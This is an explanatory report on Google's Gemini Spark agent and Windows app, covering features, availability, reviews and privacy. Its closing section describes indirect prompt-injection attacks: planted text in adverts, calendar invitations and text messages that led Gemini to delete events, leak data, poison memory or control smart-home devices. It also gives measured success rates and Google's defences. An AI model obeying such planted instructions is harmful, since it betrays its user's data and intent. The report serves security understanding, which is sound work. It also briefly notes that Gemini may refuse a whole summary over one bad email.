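Spark can carry out a scheduled task at a set time, as with a news summary at eight every morning, or in response to an event. In Google's example, Spark responds to a delayed flight by notifying the traveller and suggesting a new itinerary. On 30 June Google improved event-based schedules so that Spark could send a financial report when a share reached a certain price or a round-up when a football match ended.

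A skill is a set of saved instructions for a particular kind of job. A user might have one skill for travel and another for their email style, and Spark can use both to rebook a hotel room and send the confirmation. Users can specify a skill, but Spark can also choose one itself.

Spark can run up to 15 tasks at a time. If 15 are already running when a scheduled task is due, it doesn't run. Spark shares its computing allowance with the rest of the Gemini app, so a few demanding daily tasks could leave a subscriber with less for ordinary chat.

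### Connected apps and the Model Context Protocol

Spark does much of its work in Google's own services. In Gmail it can search, summarise, label, draft and reply. It can move or cancel meetings in Calendar, rename or delete files in Drive, and create documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

Google connected more apps to Spark over the summer, according to its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). It added its note-taking app Keep and its to-do list, Google Tasks, on 29 June. It began adding Canva, Instacart and OpenTable on 1 July, and Dropbox and the property site Zillow a week later.

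For services that Google hasn't added, Spark supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use tools on remote servers. A company sets up an MCP server that lists its tools and the information each one needs. The model chooses a tool, the harness sends the request, and the server returns the result. The same server works with other assistants that support MCP, so the company doesn't have to build a separate connection for each one.

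Bailey's *Gemini Spark* describes how to connect ZoomInfo, which sells business data. The user opens the Connected Apps page on the Gemini website, pastes in the address of ZoomInfo's server, signs in to ZoomInfo and approves the connection. After that, the user can type @ to select ZoomInfo in a task or let Spark decide when to use it. Bailey warns that some ZoomInfo tools use credits every time they run, so a daily task that runs them uses credits about thirty times a month.

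Google restricted these custom connections to English-speaking users in the United States. People could add them only on the website.

### What needs the user's approval

Like Gemini Agent, Spark is designed to ask before it spends money or sends emails. Google's help page adds submitting web forms and modifying the user's data to the list. Spark also shows its planned changes to a shared document, spreadsheet or presentation and waits for approval.

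Spark may pause at a password or payment field and give the user control of the browser. The user fills in the field and then returns control to Spark. Google tells users not to type passwords or payment details into the task thread.

In at least one exception, Spark can change or delete private items in Google Tasks in bulk without asking. Losing a to-do list is less serious than sending a bad email, but still annoying. Spark provides a link to what it changed in Google's office apps, and the user has to correct any mistakes there by hand.

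Approving actions is harder with scheduled tasks because the user may be asleep or offline when one runs. Google warns that the user may then be unable to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive. But Google's own example, a monthly check of credit card statements, involves information that many people would consider sensitive.

### Closing the laptop

Spark can keep working after the user closes their laptop if everything it needs is online. It can still use Gmail, Drive, the remote browser and the remote computer. If it needs approval, it can send a notification to the user's phone.

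A task in the user's own Chrome requires the computer to stay awake with Chrome running. If the user shuts it down partway through, Spark may switch to the remote browser and lose access to the user's signed-in accounts. If a website then asks it to sign in, Spark stops until the user takes over.

Google also says on its help page that schedules will not run "if your device is off". This seems to contradict both the announcement and the same page's warning about schedules that run while the user is offline. It most likely refers to schedules that need something on the user's own computer, but Google does not specify this.

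### Access to files on the Mac

On 30 June Google added a Spark tab to the Mac app's sidebar. In the tab, users choose "connected folders", the only folders in which Spark can open files, and they can disconnect a folder at any time. Claude Cowork had used much the same arrangement on the Mac since January.

Connecting a folder lets Spark change the files as well as read them. It can sort PDFs in the Downloads folder into subfolders, rename files, or gather information from them for a Google document. AppleInsider noted that it moves the files on the Mac itself.

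9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to macOS app for local tasks, automation* (2026) describes a setting in the app, on by default, that makes Gemini ask for approval before continuing if it can't back up a file in a connected folder. This suggests that Gemini normally backs up files before changing them. The article also includes a sample request for tidying folders, which tells Spark to show its plan first and ask where to move things. Including those instructions is a sensible precaution, at least until the user has seen how Spark behaves.

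Many Mac users were not reassured. In the top-rated comment under MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation*, a reader refused to give Spark access to the file system, calling it "the one bastion of reliability and determinism left in computing".

Two weeks later, on 14 July, Google let people start a task on their Mac from another device. In Google's example, someone who is out uses their phone to ask for a sales report saved on the Mac. Spark finds the report and emails them the total revenue from it. The user must already have set up Spark on the Mac, and the Mac must be awake. The "Keep this Mac awake to run tasks" setting stops it from going to sleep while the Gemini app is open.

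### From saved invoices to a budget spreadsheet

Google's *Gemini Spark updates* suggested asking Spark to make a budget spreadsheet from the latest invoices on a user's Mac and then update it regularly. Google did not explain which parts of this happen on the Mac, but most of the answer follows from how Spark works.

| Step | Where it happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| She connects the Invoices folder | Mac | Google's description |
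| She types the request, and the app sends it to Google | Mac, then cloud | The model runs on Google's servers |
| Spark plans the work | Cloud | The model runs on Google's servers |
| The app finds the latest invoices in the folder | Mac | Inferred, because the files are there |
| The app sends the invoices' contents to the model | Mac, then cloud | Inferred, because the model has to read them |
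| Spark picks out the suppliers, dates and amounts and adds them up | Cloud | Inferred; it may run code on the remote computer |
| Spark creates the spreadsheet in Google Sheets | Cloud | Sheets is an online service |
| The schedule starts an update | Probably cloud | Inferred |
| The app looks for new invoices | Mac, which must be on | Inferred, because the new files are there |

The folder permission controls which files Spark can access, but it doesn't keep their contents on the Mac. The PDFs stay in the folder, while the figures from them go into a spreadsheet in her Google Drive. In the similar Cowork example, the spreadsheet is saved on the user's computer.

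The regular update is the weakest part of the example. If the Mac is asleep at the scheduled time, Spark can't access invoices that have arrived since the last update. It was also unclear at first how Spark would update the spreadsheet, because Google listed editing private spreadsheets as a new ability on 14 July, two weeks after it published the example. Until then, Spark may have had to create a new spreadsheet each time.

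The photographer would also be wise to check the first few totals against the invoices, because a misread amount or an invoice counted twice would be easy to miss in a tidy spreadsheet, especially one that updates itself.

### Who could use Spark by 9 September

Google started with a small group of testers and then opened Spark to more countries and a cheaper plan over about ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Plan | Where |
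|---|---|---|
| Late May | Ultra | United States |
| 17 June | Ultra | Most countries with Gemini, but not the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Nigeria, Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan or South Korea |
| 14 July | Ultra | Everywhere with Gemini except the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria |
| 16 July | Pro | United States, in English |
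| 30 July | Pro | More than 160 additional countries |

On 14 July Google made Spark available to Ultra subscribers in every language the Gemini app supports. Two days later the lowest price for Spark in the United States fell from about $100 a month to $20. Free users still had no access (Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*), and neither did subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan. Google later renamed the feature and made it free in six countries, including the United States (Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*).

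At the end of July, Google announced that Spark was "now available worldwide", but a footnote to Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026) excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria.

Users also had to be at least 18, have a personal Google account rather than a work or school one, and keep a setting called Keep Activity turned on, which affects what Google stores about their use of Gemini. Google planned a separate version for companies that use Gemini Enterprise. According to Android Authority, that version would connect to services including Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive.

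In late August, Google still described Spark in the Mac app as an English-language feature for Ultra subscribers, so people on the $20 plan probably had to use Spark on the website or their phone instead. From 26 August, paying users in the United States could also use Spark by voice through Gemini Live.

Windows users who met the general requirements could open Spark on the Gemini website and upload files to a task or add them from Drive, but they couldn't connect a folder on their PC.

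### How well Spark completed tasks

No independent tester appears to have published a measured success rate for Spark by 9 September. Most of the available evidence comes from journalists who tried a few tasks on their own accounts, without repeating them or scoring the results consistently.

In *I put Google’s 24/7 AI assistant Gemini Spark to work* (2026), the reporter asked Spark for five articles to read but received four, because Spark had interpreted the request as "4-5". One link led to a redirect page that didn't forward to the article. The reporter still liked most of the suggestions and found Spark useful overall.

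In *Google's Gemini Spark AI Agent Plans a Birthday Party*, Rogers gave Spark a more personal task. Spark had access to his emails, documents and calendar, but when planning the party it did not identify his boyfriend as the most important person to include. The mistake is revealing because connecting those accounts is supposed to give Spark knowledge of the user's life.

Peters (2026), in *Gemini’s new AI agent is about as good as Google’s demo*, gave the most favourable verdict, calling Spark "shockingly good" at doing things for the user. He still doubted that it was worth the money and the possible loss of privacy. If he had the $100 plan in mind, his objection to the price became much weaker in July.

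These trials show that Spark could do useful work but made mistakes a careful person wouldn't make. They can't show how often it made such mistakes. Getting four articles instead of five hardly matters, but the same error with invoices would make the photographer's budget wrong.

Google published scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model behind Spark. It scored 83.6% on MCP Atlas, which tests whether a model can complete tasks using tools connected through MCP, and 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests it on command-line tasks. MCP Atlas is closer to Spark's work, and the model failed about one in six of its tasks. Spark's failure rate could be higher or lower, because it uses different tools and can ask the user for help.

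## 10 September 2026: what the Windows app did at launch

On 10 September 2026, Google released the Gemini app, including Spark, for Windows. Pettigrew, a director of product management for the Gemini app, announced it in a short post and suggested three uses. The first was getting quick help without leaving other work, such as a fact-check on a document or title ideas for a presentation. The second was longer work in a full window, such as giving Spark a task or asking Gemini to draft a project summary from Gmail and Google Drive. The third was making pictures with Nano Banana, Google's image model, and videos with its newer model, Gemini Omni.

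Google's post on X that day, which Kerns reproduced, also suggested using the app to polish drafts and summarise long documents. Windows users had to upload those documents or paste them in.

The app needs Windows 10 or later. Google's download page lists an x64 version for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors and an ARM64 version for the Arm chips in some newer laptops. Lilly (2026), in *Google Gemini Just Leveled-Up With A New App For Windows*, described the Intel and AMD group as "x86", which can also include 32-bit systems. Google lists no 32-bit version, so a PC with the 32-bit edition of Windows 10 probably can't run the app.

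These requirements are generous because they include Windows 10, which many people still use even though Microsoft ended regular support for it in October 2025. A ten-year-old Windows PC may be able to run the Gemini app, whereas Google doesn't support the app on Intel Macs, even those only five years old.

Google released the app in every country and language in which it offers Gemini. The app was free and, according to PPC Land, Gemini carried no ads. Its potential audience was large, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reported 950 million monthly Gemini users across all devices for the second quarter of 2026.

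The app synced chat history and Gemini's memory, the details it keeps about a user from one chat to the next. Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini App for Windows* listed a sidebar with the chat history, a daily briefing, notebooks, the user's documents and media, and the image and video tools. Users could open the app from the taskbar or its system tray icon, but Google mainly promoted the keyboard shortcut.

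### Why Alt+Space was already crowded

Alt+Space opened the window menu in Windows long before AI assistants existed. The menu lists commands such as minimise, maximise and close, and is useful to people who work without a mouse. It can also bring back a window that has ended up off the screen, because its Move command works with the arrow keys.

ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's own search app all used the same key combination before Gemini. TechRadar's *Forget the Copilot key* called it "a little crowded". In May 2026, according to PPC Land, the technology writer Dave Taylor published a guide to the conflict between Copilot and ChatGPT on a single PC.

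When Gemini is running and has reserved Alt+Space, the shortcut opens Gemini instead of the window menu. Windows checks whether a program has reserved a shortcut before passing the keys to the active window, which would normally open the menu. Users can still open the menu in most programs by right-clicking the title bar.

If two assistants try to reserve the same key combination, the first normally gets it. Windows reports the failure to the second program but doesn't ask the user to choose. That program's developer decides whether it shows a warning, tries another combination or does nothing. Google didn't explain in its launch post what Gemini does in this case.

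A program can get around this system by using what Microsoft calls a low-level keyboard hook, which receives each key press before Windows checks the reservations and can block it from going further. Google hasn't published which method Gemini uses, so the order in which the programs start is a good but not certain guide to which one will open.

### A PC with several assistants

Suppose a PC already has ChatGPT Classic and Google's search app, both set to Alt+Space. ChatGPT started first, so it has reserved the shortcut. The owner then installs Gemini. If all three programs use ordinary reservations and try to reserve the shortcut only once, at startup, the results should be as follows.

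| What the owner does | What Alt+Space then opens |
|---|---|
| Installs and opens Gemini | ChatGPT, which still has the reservation |
| Quits ChatGPT completely | The window menu, because the other two requests have already failed |
| Quits Gemini and opens it again | Gemini |
| Restarts the PC | Whichever program reserves the combination first |
| Gives Gemini and the search app different shortcuts | ChatGPT, as long as it is running |

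A restart is the most confusing case because programs that open at login don't always finish loading in the same order, so Alt+Space could open ChatGPT one day and Gemini the next. Closing a program's window may not free the shortcut, because the program can keep running in the system tray. If the PC also has Claude, its usual Ctrl+Alt+Space shortcut should still work.

The simplest solution is to keep Alt+Space for the assistant the owner uses most and change the shortcuts for the others. The owner can change Gemini's shortcut in the app's settings, after opening the app from the taskbar or the system tray. Users can choose from several preset shortcuts or create their own, according to *Google Releases Gemini App for Windows*.

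An unusual key combination is safest because a system-wide shortcut overrides the same keys inside other programs. Someone who managed to assign Ctrl+B to Gemini, for example, would lose the shortcut for bold text in Word.

### The Mac and Windows apps compared

The two apps offered much the same features through Google's servers but differed in what they could do with the computer itself. The table compares them as of 10 September.

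| Feature | Mac app | Windows app |
|---|---|---|
| System | macOS 15 or later, Apple Silicon | Windows 10 or later, x64 or ARM64 |
| Default shortcut | Option+Space for the small bar, Option+Shift+Space for the full window | Alt+Space |
| Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar | Yes | Yes |
| Synced chats and memory | Yes | Yes |
| Images with Nano Banana | Yes | Yes |
| Video with Gemini Omni | Subscribers | Subscribers |
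| Gemini Spark | Eligible subscribers | Eligible subscribers |
| Spark in folders on the computer | Yes | No |
| Screen or window sharing | Yes | No |
| Dictation and editing by voice | Yes, in English | No |

The Mac app's five-month lead explains only part of the difference, because even the first Mac version had window sharing.

Suppose a bookkeeper finds an odd result in a spreadsheet. On a Mac, she can share the window with Gemini and ask what is wrong. On Windows, she has to copy the relevant cells into the chat, attach the file or take a screenshot. These steps are easy, but she has to know in advance which part of the spreadsheet matters. Google's older search app for Windows could share the screen, so it might have been a better choice for this question.

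Google acknowledged these gaps on its download page and promised that more would come to Windows "over time". As PPC Land noted, Google gave no schedule.

### Whether Spark could use files on the PC

Android Authority's launch report contradicts the table on local files. Kerns wrote that the Windows app let Spark work with files on the computer once the user enabled access, and repeated the claim in the article's opening summary.

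Google's own description is more convincing. Its download page attributed connecting local folders specifically to "the Gemini macOS app". Pettigrew's launch post didn't mention local files, although access to them would have been one of the app's best selling points. Sorting a messy Downloads folder would have given people a much better reason to use the app instead of the browser than suggesting titles for a presentation.

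Kerns also didn't describe connecting a folder or running a task on Windows. He linked the feature to an earlier article about Spark on the Mac, so he may have assumed the two apps worked the same way. That would have been an easy mistake, because Google promoted both on one page under the heading "Your desktop, powered by Gemini".

Spark very likely couldn't open folders on a Windows PC at launch. Eligible users could still upload a copy of a local file. For a single report, that might work about as well as opening the folder, but Spark couldn't rename the original, look through the rest of the folder or detect new files.

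The lack of folder access mattered most for repetitive work. Someone with 200 scanned receipts would have had to upload them in batches and then rename the originals by hand. On a Mac, they could have connected the folder instead. Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work already offered this kind of access on Windows.

### Who could use what

The app was "available globally", but not all of its features were. In a footnote to the launch post, Pettigrew said that Spark and Omni required a Google AI subscription, that users had to be at least 18 and that availability varied. The footnote didn't list the countries. The best guide is Google's summer documentation for Spark, which predates the Windows app.

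Free users in Germany could install the app, chat, make images and connect it to Gmail and Drive. They couldn't use Spark, even with a subscription, because Google excluded the European Economic Area. A subscription might have given them Omni, but this was worth checking first because, according to PPC Land, Google had excluded the European Union and the United Kingdom from an Omni feature for YouTube Shorts in May.

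A Pro subscriber in the United States could probably use both Spark and Omni for $19.99 a month, if they met Spark's other requirements. Spark was less certain because Google had still described it in the Mac app as an Ultra feature in late August. But the Windows footnote didn't mention Ultra, and Pro subscribers already had Spark on the website, which the Windows app closely resembled. The footnote's reference to Google AI subscriptions was too broad, because the cheaper Plus plan was also one but didn't include Spark.

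Access to the app with a work account depended first on the employer. When Google brought its assistant to Chrome for business customers, it let administrators allow or block the assistant, using one setting for Chrome and another for the Gemini app as a whole (Google, 2025). Google also applied its existing Gemini controls to the Mac app, so an employer that had blocked Gemini on the web had probably blocked it in the Windows app.

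An employee whose company allowed Gemini could ask it for the project summary in Google's example, but couldn't give the job to Spark, which didn't support work or school accounts. PPC Land pointed out that this was awkward because most of Google's examples were office tasks. The employee could sign in with a personal account and subscription, but Spark would then have access to their private Gmail and Drive. To use it for work, they would have to upload company documents to a personal account, which many employers forbid.

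### How "native" and "lightweight" the app was

Engadget called the app native, but Li's comparison with the Gemini website is more useful because it describes what the user sees. However, the app's resemblance to a website doesn't prove how Google built it.

Windows developers have two common ways to put a website inside a program. They can use WebView2, a version of the engine behind Microsoft's Edge browser, or include a copy of Chromium, the open-source project that Chrome and Edge are built on. Either method would explain how the Windows app could offer nearly everything on the Gemini website at launch. It would also let Google change much of the app by updating the website, without asking users to install anything.

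Google emphasized that its team had written the Mac app entirely in Swift, but its Windows announcement included no similar claim. That is weak evidence, though it fits Li's description. Users can check in Task Manager, the Windows tool that lists running programs, where WebView2 processes usually appear under the app that started them.

Most people care less about how the app is built than how well it works. Google could still add screen sharing or folder access to a web-based program. The likely drawback is memory use, because a browser engine needs a fair amount of memory even to display a simple page.

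Pettigrew described the app as "lightweight and quiet" and promised that it wouldn't slow down the PC. Google gave no figures for memory use, processor use or installation size. Chrome Unboxed restated the claim as the app running "without hogging memory", which was more than Google had promised.

Part of the claim is easy to believe, because the Gemini model runs on Google's servers and a difficult question shouldn't make the PC work much harder than an easy one. The app still has to stay in memory for its shortcut to work, and it opens a window on top of whatever the user is already running. A modern PC with 16 GB of memory would probably run it without trouble, but Google also invited owners of old Windows 10 laptops with 4 GB to install the app, and those laptops might have trouble.

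No launch review seems to have tested the app's memory use, although a simple test would take only a few minutes. The tester would open the same chat in the app and in a browser tab, then compare their total memory use in Task Manager. The app's total would need to include all of its processes, since browser engines divide their work among several and the first one listed may be small. A second reading with the window closed would show how much memory the app uses in the background to keep the shortcut available.

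For someone who always has Chrome open, one more tab may well use less memory than a separate program with its own browser engine. Someone who opened a browser only to use Gemini might find that the app uses less memory.

### The first reviews

Headlines on release day ranged from Mashable's "Hallelujah, there's finally a Gemini app for Windows" to PCWorld's "I tried the Gemini app for Windows. It wasted my time".

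TechRadar published one of the most positive reviews the next day. Its writer, Graham Barlow, found the shortcut "remarkably convenient" and considered it the easiest way to use Gemini on Windows, though he saw room for improvement. The original headline said he was already using it "constantly", although the app had been out for only a day. His praise was mostly for the shortcut, which doesn't take long to judge.

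Droid Life (2026) was also enthusiastic and said this wasn't "half baked" access to Gemini, because the app connected to Google's services and included Nano Banana. But the article was a brief announcement and described no tests. Its description was fair if the app is compared with the Gemini website, but Mac users had reason to disagree.

Lilly wrote that the release wasn't groundbreaking but that a floating window was a bit more convenient than a browser tab. This seems about right for people who use Gemini several times a day while working in other programs. Those who had already installed the Gemini website as a web app gained little except the shortcut.

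The harshest detailed review came from Poland. *Gemini trafiło na Windowsa, ale nie instalujcie. Brakuje kluczowych funkcji* (Malinowski, 2026) told readers not to install the app because it lacked key functions. Malinowski reported that simple jobs such as deleting emails and finding files barely worked, and that Gemini asked him many questions but then achieved little. He also thought ChatGPT worked with a better range of outside services, and he disliked having to pay for some of the features Google advertised. He preferred to stay with the browser version, which didn't take up disk space.

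Malinowski didn't list his requests or say how often each one failed, so his review can't show how reliable Gemini was. Google may also have intended Gemini to ask some of its questions, since an assistant that deletes emails without checking would be worse than one that asks too often.

Malinowski's location may explain some of the trouble. He told readers that the app would give them access to Spark, Google's agent, but Google didn't offer Spark in the European Economic Area, which includes Poland. If he tested the app there, he was asking the ordinary Gemini assistant to do the kind of work Google had built Spark to do.

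Most of his complaints, including Gemini's trouble deleting his emails, would probably have applied to the Gemini website as well, because the same service handled the requests. They are still a good reason to doubt Google's promises about Gmail and Drive.

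## What the app can read, where the data goes, and how an agent can be misled

Gemini has to read someone's email to answer questions about it, and what it reads is subject to Google's rules for both Gemini and Gmail. The rules for personal accounts are in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which Google revised on 13 October 2026, and in a set of questions and answers, which it updated on 26 October.

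Google receives the text of each prompt a user types and the contents of any file they attach, along with technical details such as the device type, operating system and any crash reports. It also gets the user's general area, from their IP address or from the home or work address in their Google account. Google's privacy notice covers phones and cars as well as computers, so it doesn't show exactly which details the Windows app collects.

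Once a user connects Gmail, Gemini can look up messages when it needs them to answer a question. The notice allows Google to use information from connected apps to improve Gemini, though it doesn't describe training on whole inboxes. A message that Gemini retrieves for an answer could therefore end up in training data or be seen by a human reviewer, and the person who wrote it can't control this. Disconnecting Gmail later doesn't remove anything from saved chats, and if the user deletes an email, Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

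Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show people ads, and promises to tell users if that changes.

### What Keep Activity changes

Most of what happens to a chat depends on the Keep Activity setting. When it is on, Google saves the chat and can use it to train its models. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a sample. Google removes the link to the user's account before it sends a chat to a contractor, but a name and address in the chat can still identify the user. Google tells users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

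| Type of chat | How long Google keeps it | Used to train models | Read by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Activity on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Yes | A sample |
| Keep Activity off | 72 hours | No, unless the user sends feedback | For safety and security |
| Temporary chat | 72 hours | No | For safety and security |
| Any chat a reviewer has read to improve Gemini | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the original | Yes | Yes |
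| Work account | 3, 18 or 36 months, as the employer chooses | Not without permission | Not without permission |

Users can easily undo the effect of turning off Keep Activity by accident when they send feedback. Reporting a bad answer also sends Google the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps. Google may keep that material for up to three years.

Gmail and Drive don't work in Gemini with Keep Activity off, and neither does Spark. People with personal accounts therefore can't get inbox summaries while keeping their chats out of Google's training data. Google promoted the Windows app largely on its connection to Gmail and Drive, so many of its users will need the less private setting.

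A temporary chat doesn't solve this, because it can't use those connected apps either. It is more useful for a private question that has nothing to do with email. In August 2026, before the Windows app came out, Google's *Use Gemini Apps* listed temporary chats only for the website and the phone apps. The Windows app may well have them too.

Work accounts have better data protection terms than personal accounts. Google promises business customers that, without their permission, it won't let people review their prompts or documents or use them to train models outside their organisation. Gemini can open only the files the employee can already open. Administrators decide how long to keep chats and can check logs of how staff use Gemini. An employee who gets around a blocked feature by uploading a company document to a personal account loses all of these protections.

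### Whether these rules cover the Windows app

Neither Google's consumer notice nor its rules for work accounts mention the Windows app. The consumer notice applies only to a list of products, including the website, the phone apps and the Mac app. On 26 October, more than six weeks after the Windows app's release, it still wasn't on the list. The rules for work accounts mention the website, phones and Chrome, but no desktop app.

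The Windows app is probably missing from the notice because Google is slow to update it. The 5 May version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* left out the Mac app, which had been available for almost three weeks, and Google later added it. The Windows app also closely resembles the website and saves chats to the same account, so Google is unlikely to treat a question differently because the user asked it in the app. Still, the notice covers "only" the products on its list, and a company lawyer who has to approve the app could reasonably ask Google to confirm that the notice applies to it.

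### An email that gives orders

Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarise her inbox, which contains a note from her manager, a delivery notice and an advert from a garden furniture shop. The shop has included a sentence in the advert asking AI assistants to mention its sale first. The user would ignore that sentence if she saw it, but if Gemini obeys it, her summary will begin with the sale.

This is prompt injection, in which an AI system mistakes text in an email, file or web page for an instruction from its user. It is possible because the model receives the user's request and the emails as one long piece of text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, acknowledges that current models don't perfectly separate instructions they should trust from data they shouldn't. It also reports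 that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they follow the attacker's instructions better too.

The garden shop only wanted attention, but a thief would need the assistant to do more. Whether he could succeed depends on what the user has allowed the assistant to do.

The serious risk comes when one assistant can see private data, reads text from strangers and can act. A stranger can then write text that gets the assistant to find something private and send it out. The risk is smaller when one of these is missing. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but can only write summaries can still mislead the user. If it can send messages but reads only the user's own notes, a stranger has no way to give it orders. An agent that browses the web without access to the user's accounts may do something silly, but it can't reveal private data from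 them.

Gmail provides two of these, because an inbox is full of private information and anyone who knows the address can add text to it. Spark adds the power to act, although Google designed it to ask before sending an email. Even a plain chat has some of this power, because a link in an answer can carry information to whoever runs the linked website.

At launch, the Windows app couldn't open folders on the PC, so planted text couldn't make it search them. But an attack on the user's online accounts would be hard to notice from the PC, because the email, the model and the action would all be on Google's servers, where the PC's antivirus program couldn't check them.

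### Attacks on Gemini through invitations and messages

The best-known attacks on Gemini started with calendar invitations. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated 14 of them on their own accounts, using the Gemini website, the phone app and Google Assistant. They put instructions in invitations, emails and shared documents, which an attacker could send knowing only the victim's email address. They then asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings they had. Across these attacks, Gemini deleted calendar events, leaked the subject of an email, started a Zoom video call and opened the windows of a smart home.

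The researchers scored each attack for damage and likelihood, using a method adapted from car security, and rated 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, though the list in their paper shows ten out of 14, or 71%. The worst attacks used features of phones and Google Assistant, such as opening other apps or controlling the home. Only two of the demonstrations were on the Gemini website, the closest match for the Windows app. One planted false information in Gemini's memory and the other changed the user's calendar. The researchers rated these low and medium risk.

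The memory attack may matter more than its low rating suggests, because Gemini's memory follows the user between devices. According to Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini*, researchers at SafeBreach, Yair's company, later used text messages to plant instructions in the memory of Gemini on Android. A message to someone's phone could therefore affect what Gemini does on their PC. In June, *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp* (Caswell, 2026) reported what seems to be the same flaw.

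Google received the invitation study's findings in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to fix the problems. It then added more confirmation prompts, stricter checks on links and better detection of planted text. Kaspersky reported that Google had fixed the flaws described in both studies.

The security company Check Point found a similar problem in ChatGPT. An attacker could have hidden instructions in a shared conversation and used them to copy data from the victim's connected Gmail to another ChatGPT account, while the visible answer looked normal. OpenAI had already patched the flaw when Divya (2026) described it in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* on 9 September 2026, the day before Gemini's Windows app came out.

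### How often the attacks work

A demonstration proves that an attack can work, but not how often. Three studies have measured how often attacks on Gemini models succeed, and their results differ widely.

Shi and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that had no defences against prompt injection. They wrote thousands of imaginary conversations containing a secret, such as a passport number. In each conversation, the user then asked for a summary of an email or a calendar event in which an attacker had planted text. The attack counted as a success only if Gemini used a tool to pass on the secret. Three automated methods kept rewriting the planted text to make it more effective. In every setting, at least one of them succeeded on more than 70% of the 500 test examples.

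That figure describes the model without the extra safeguards in Google's public version, and the researchers assumed that Gemini would always open the attacker's message. More worryingly, many of the defences they tried did well against a fixed list of attacks but failed when the attacker made small changes.

The largest test was a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed, a contestant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, which closely resembles the inbox example, the user asks for her urgent emails, and a marketing message gets the agent to mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

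Contestants' attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). At least one attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in each of the 37 scenarios that counted. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper and Google's did not, so the results call for some caution. But the contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't have singled Gemini out.

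Real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt, because the contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound. But sending an email costs almost nothing, so even a 0.5% success rate would be worthwhile for someone who sends thousands.

The organisers then took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition. It was vulnerable to 16% of them, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that difference comes from how the attacks were chosen, since some were included because they had worked on 2.5 Pro. But the difference is large enough that Google had probably made real progress too.

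Gemini 3 Pro did much worse in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), where 56.3% of planted-text attacks succeeded against an agent that used the model. The tasks appear to be legal ones, such as preparing court documents. The success rate was about 65% against agents based on GPT-5.2 and below 13% against those based on Claude Opus 4.6.

So the same Gemini model has a failure rate of 16% in one study and 56.3% in another. The studies used different attacks, tools and definitions of success, and neither tested the Gemini app with Google's full set of safeguards. By November 2026 the app also offered newer models. None of these percentages is a good estimate of the risk to someone using Gemini on Windows. The studies do show that planted text was still a practical way to attack Gemini models in 2026, and that some competitors' models resisted it better.

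### Google's defences

In June 2025 Google described five layers of protection. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise malicious text, check emails and files for planted instructions. Google also reminds the main model to stick to the user's request. It removes suspicious links, asks users to confirm certain actions, and notifies them when it has dealt with a threat.

By April 2026, Google had also introduced rules that limit how an agent can combine its tools, as described in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). These rules are valuable because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack and can be changed faster than a model can be retrained. Google also retrains Gemini on invented variations of known attacks to teach it to ignore them. The company finds new attacks through its own testers, automated tools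 and rewards for outside researchers.

If these defences detect the garden shop's advert, the user may see a security warning and a summary that leaves the advert out. Gemini may also refuse to summarise any of her emails, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. Refusing is safer than obeying the advert, but it means one bad email can leave her without a summary.

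There is little public evidence of how well these defences work. Gavish wrote that Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with each defence switched on and then off, which is a sensible way to measure its effect. He also wrote that training had lowered the success rate of attacks, but he didn't publish the rates. The only percentage in his post, 75%, is the increase in Google's production of artificial test data. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good set of defences would bring all 14 of their attacks down to medium risk or lower, but they did so by rescoring the attacks on paper.

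The best outside evidence is probably the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro in the competition's follow-up test. That test covered only the model, not the classifiers, link checks or confirmation prompts.

### The risks that remain

Google doesn't claim to have fixed prompt injection. Gavish wrote that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and Shi and colleagues wrote that training alone can't fully solve it.

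Google has strengthened its warnings to users as Gemini has gained more power to act. In May, Google advised people in its privacy notice to monitor Gemini's browsing closely. By October, it was also warning that Gemini might unexpectedly make purchases or share data with third parties. Google takes no responsibility for securing the custom apps that users connect, and says these apps could expose users' passwords and accounts.

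Confirmation prompts are a good last defence against a stolen file or an unwanted payment, provided the user reads them. People who approve twenty harmless requests a day may not look carefully at the next one. The Android study also found a way to get a user to say "yes" to an action they hadn't understood, although Google has since fixed that flaw.

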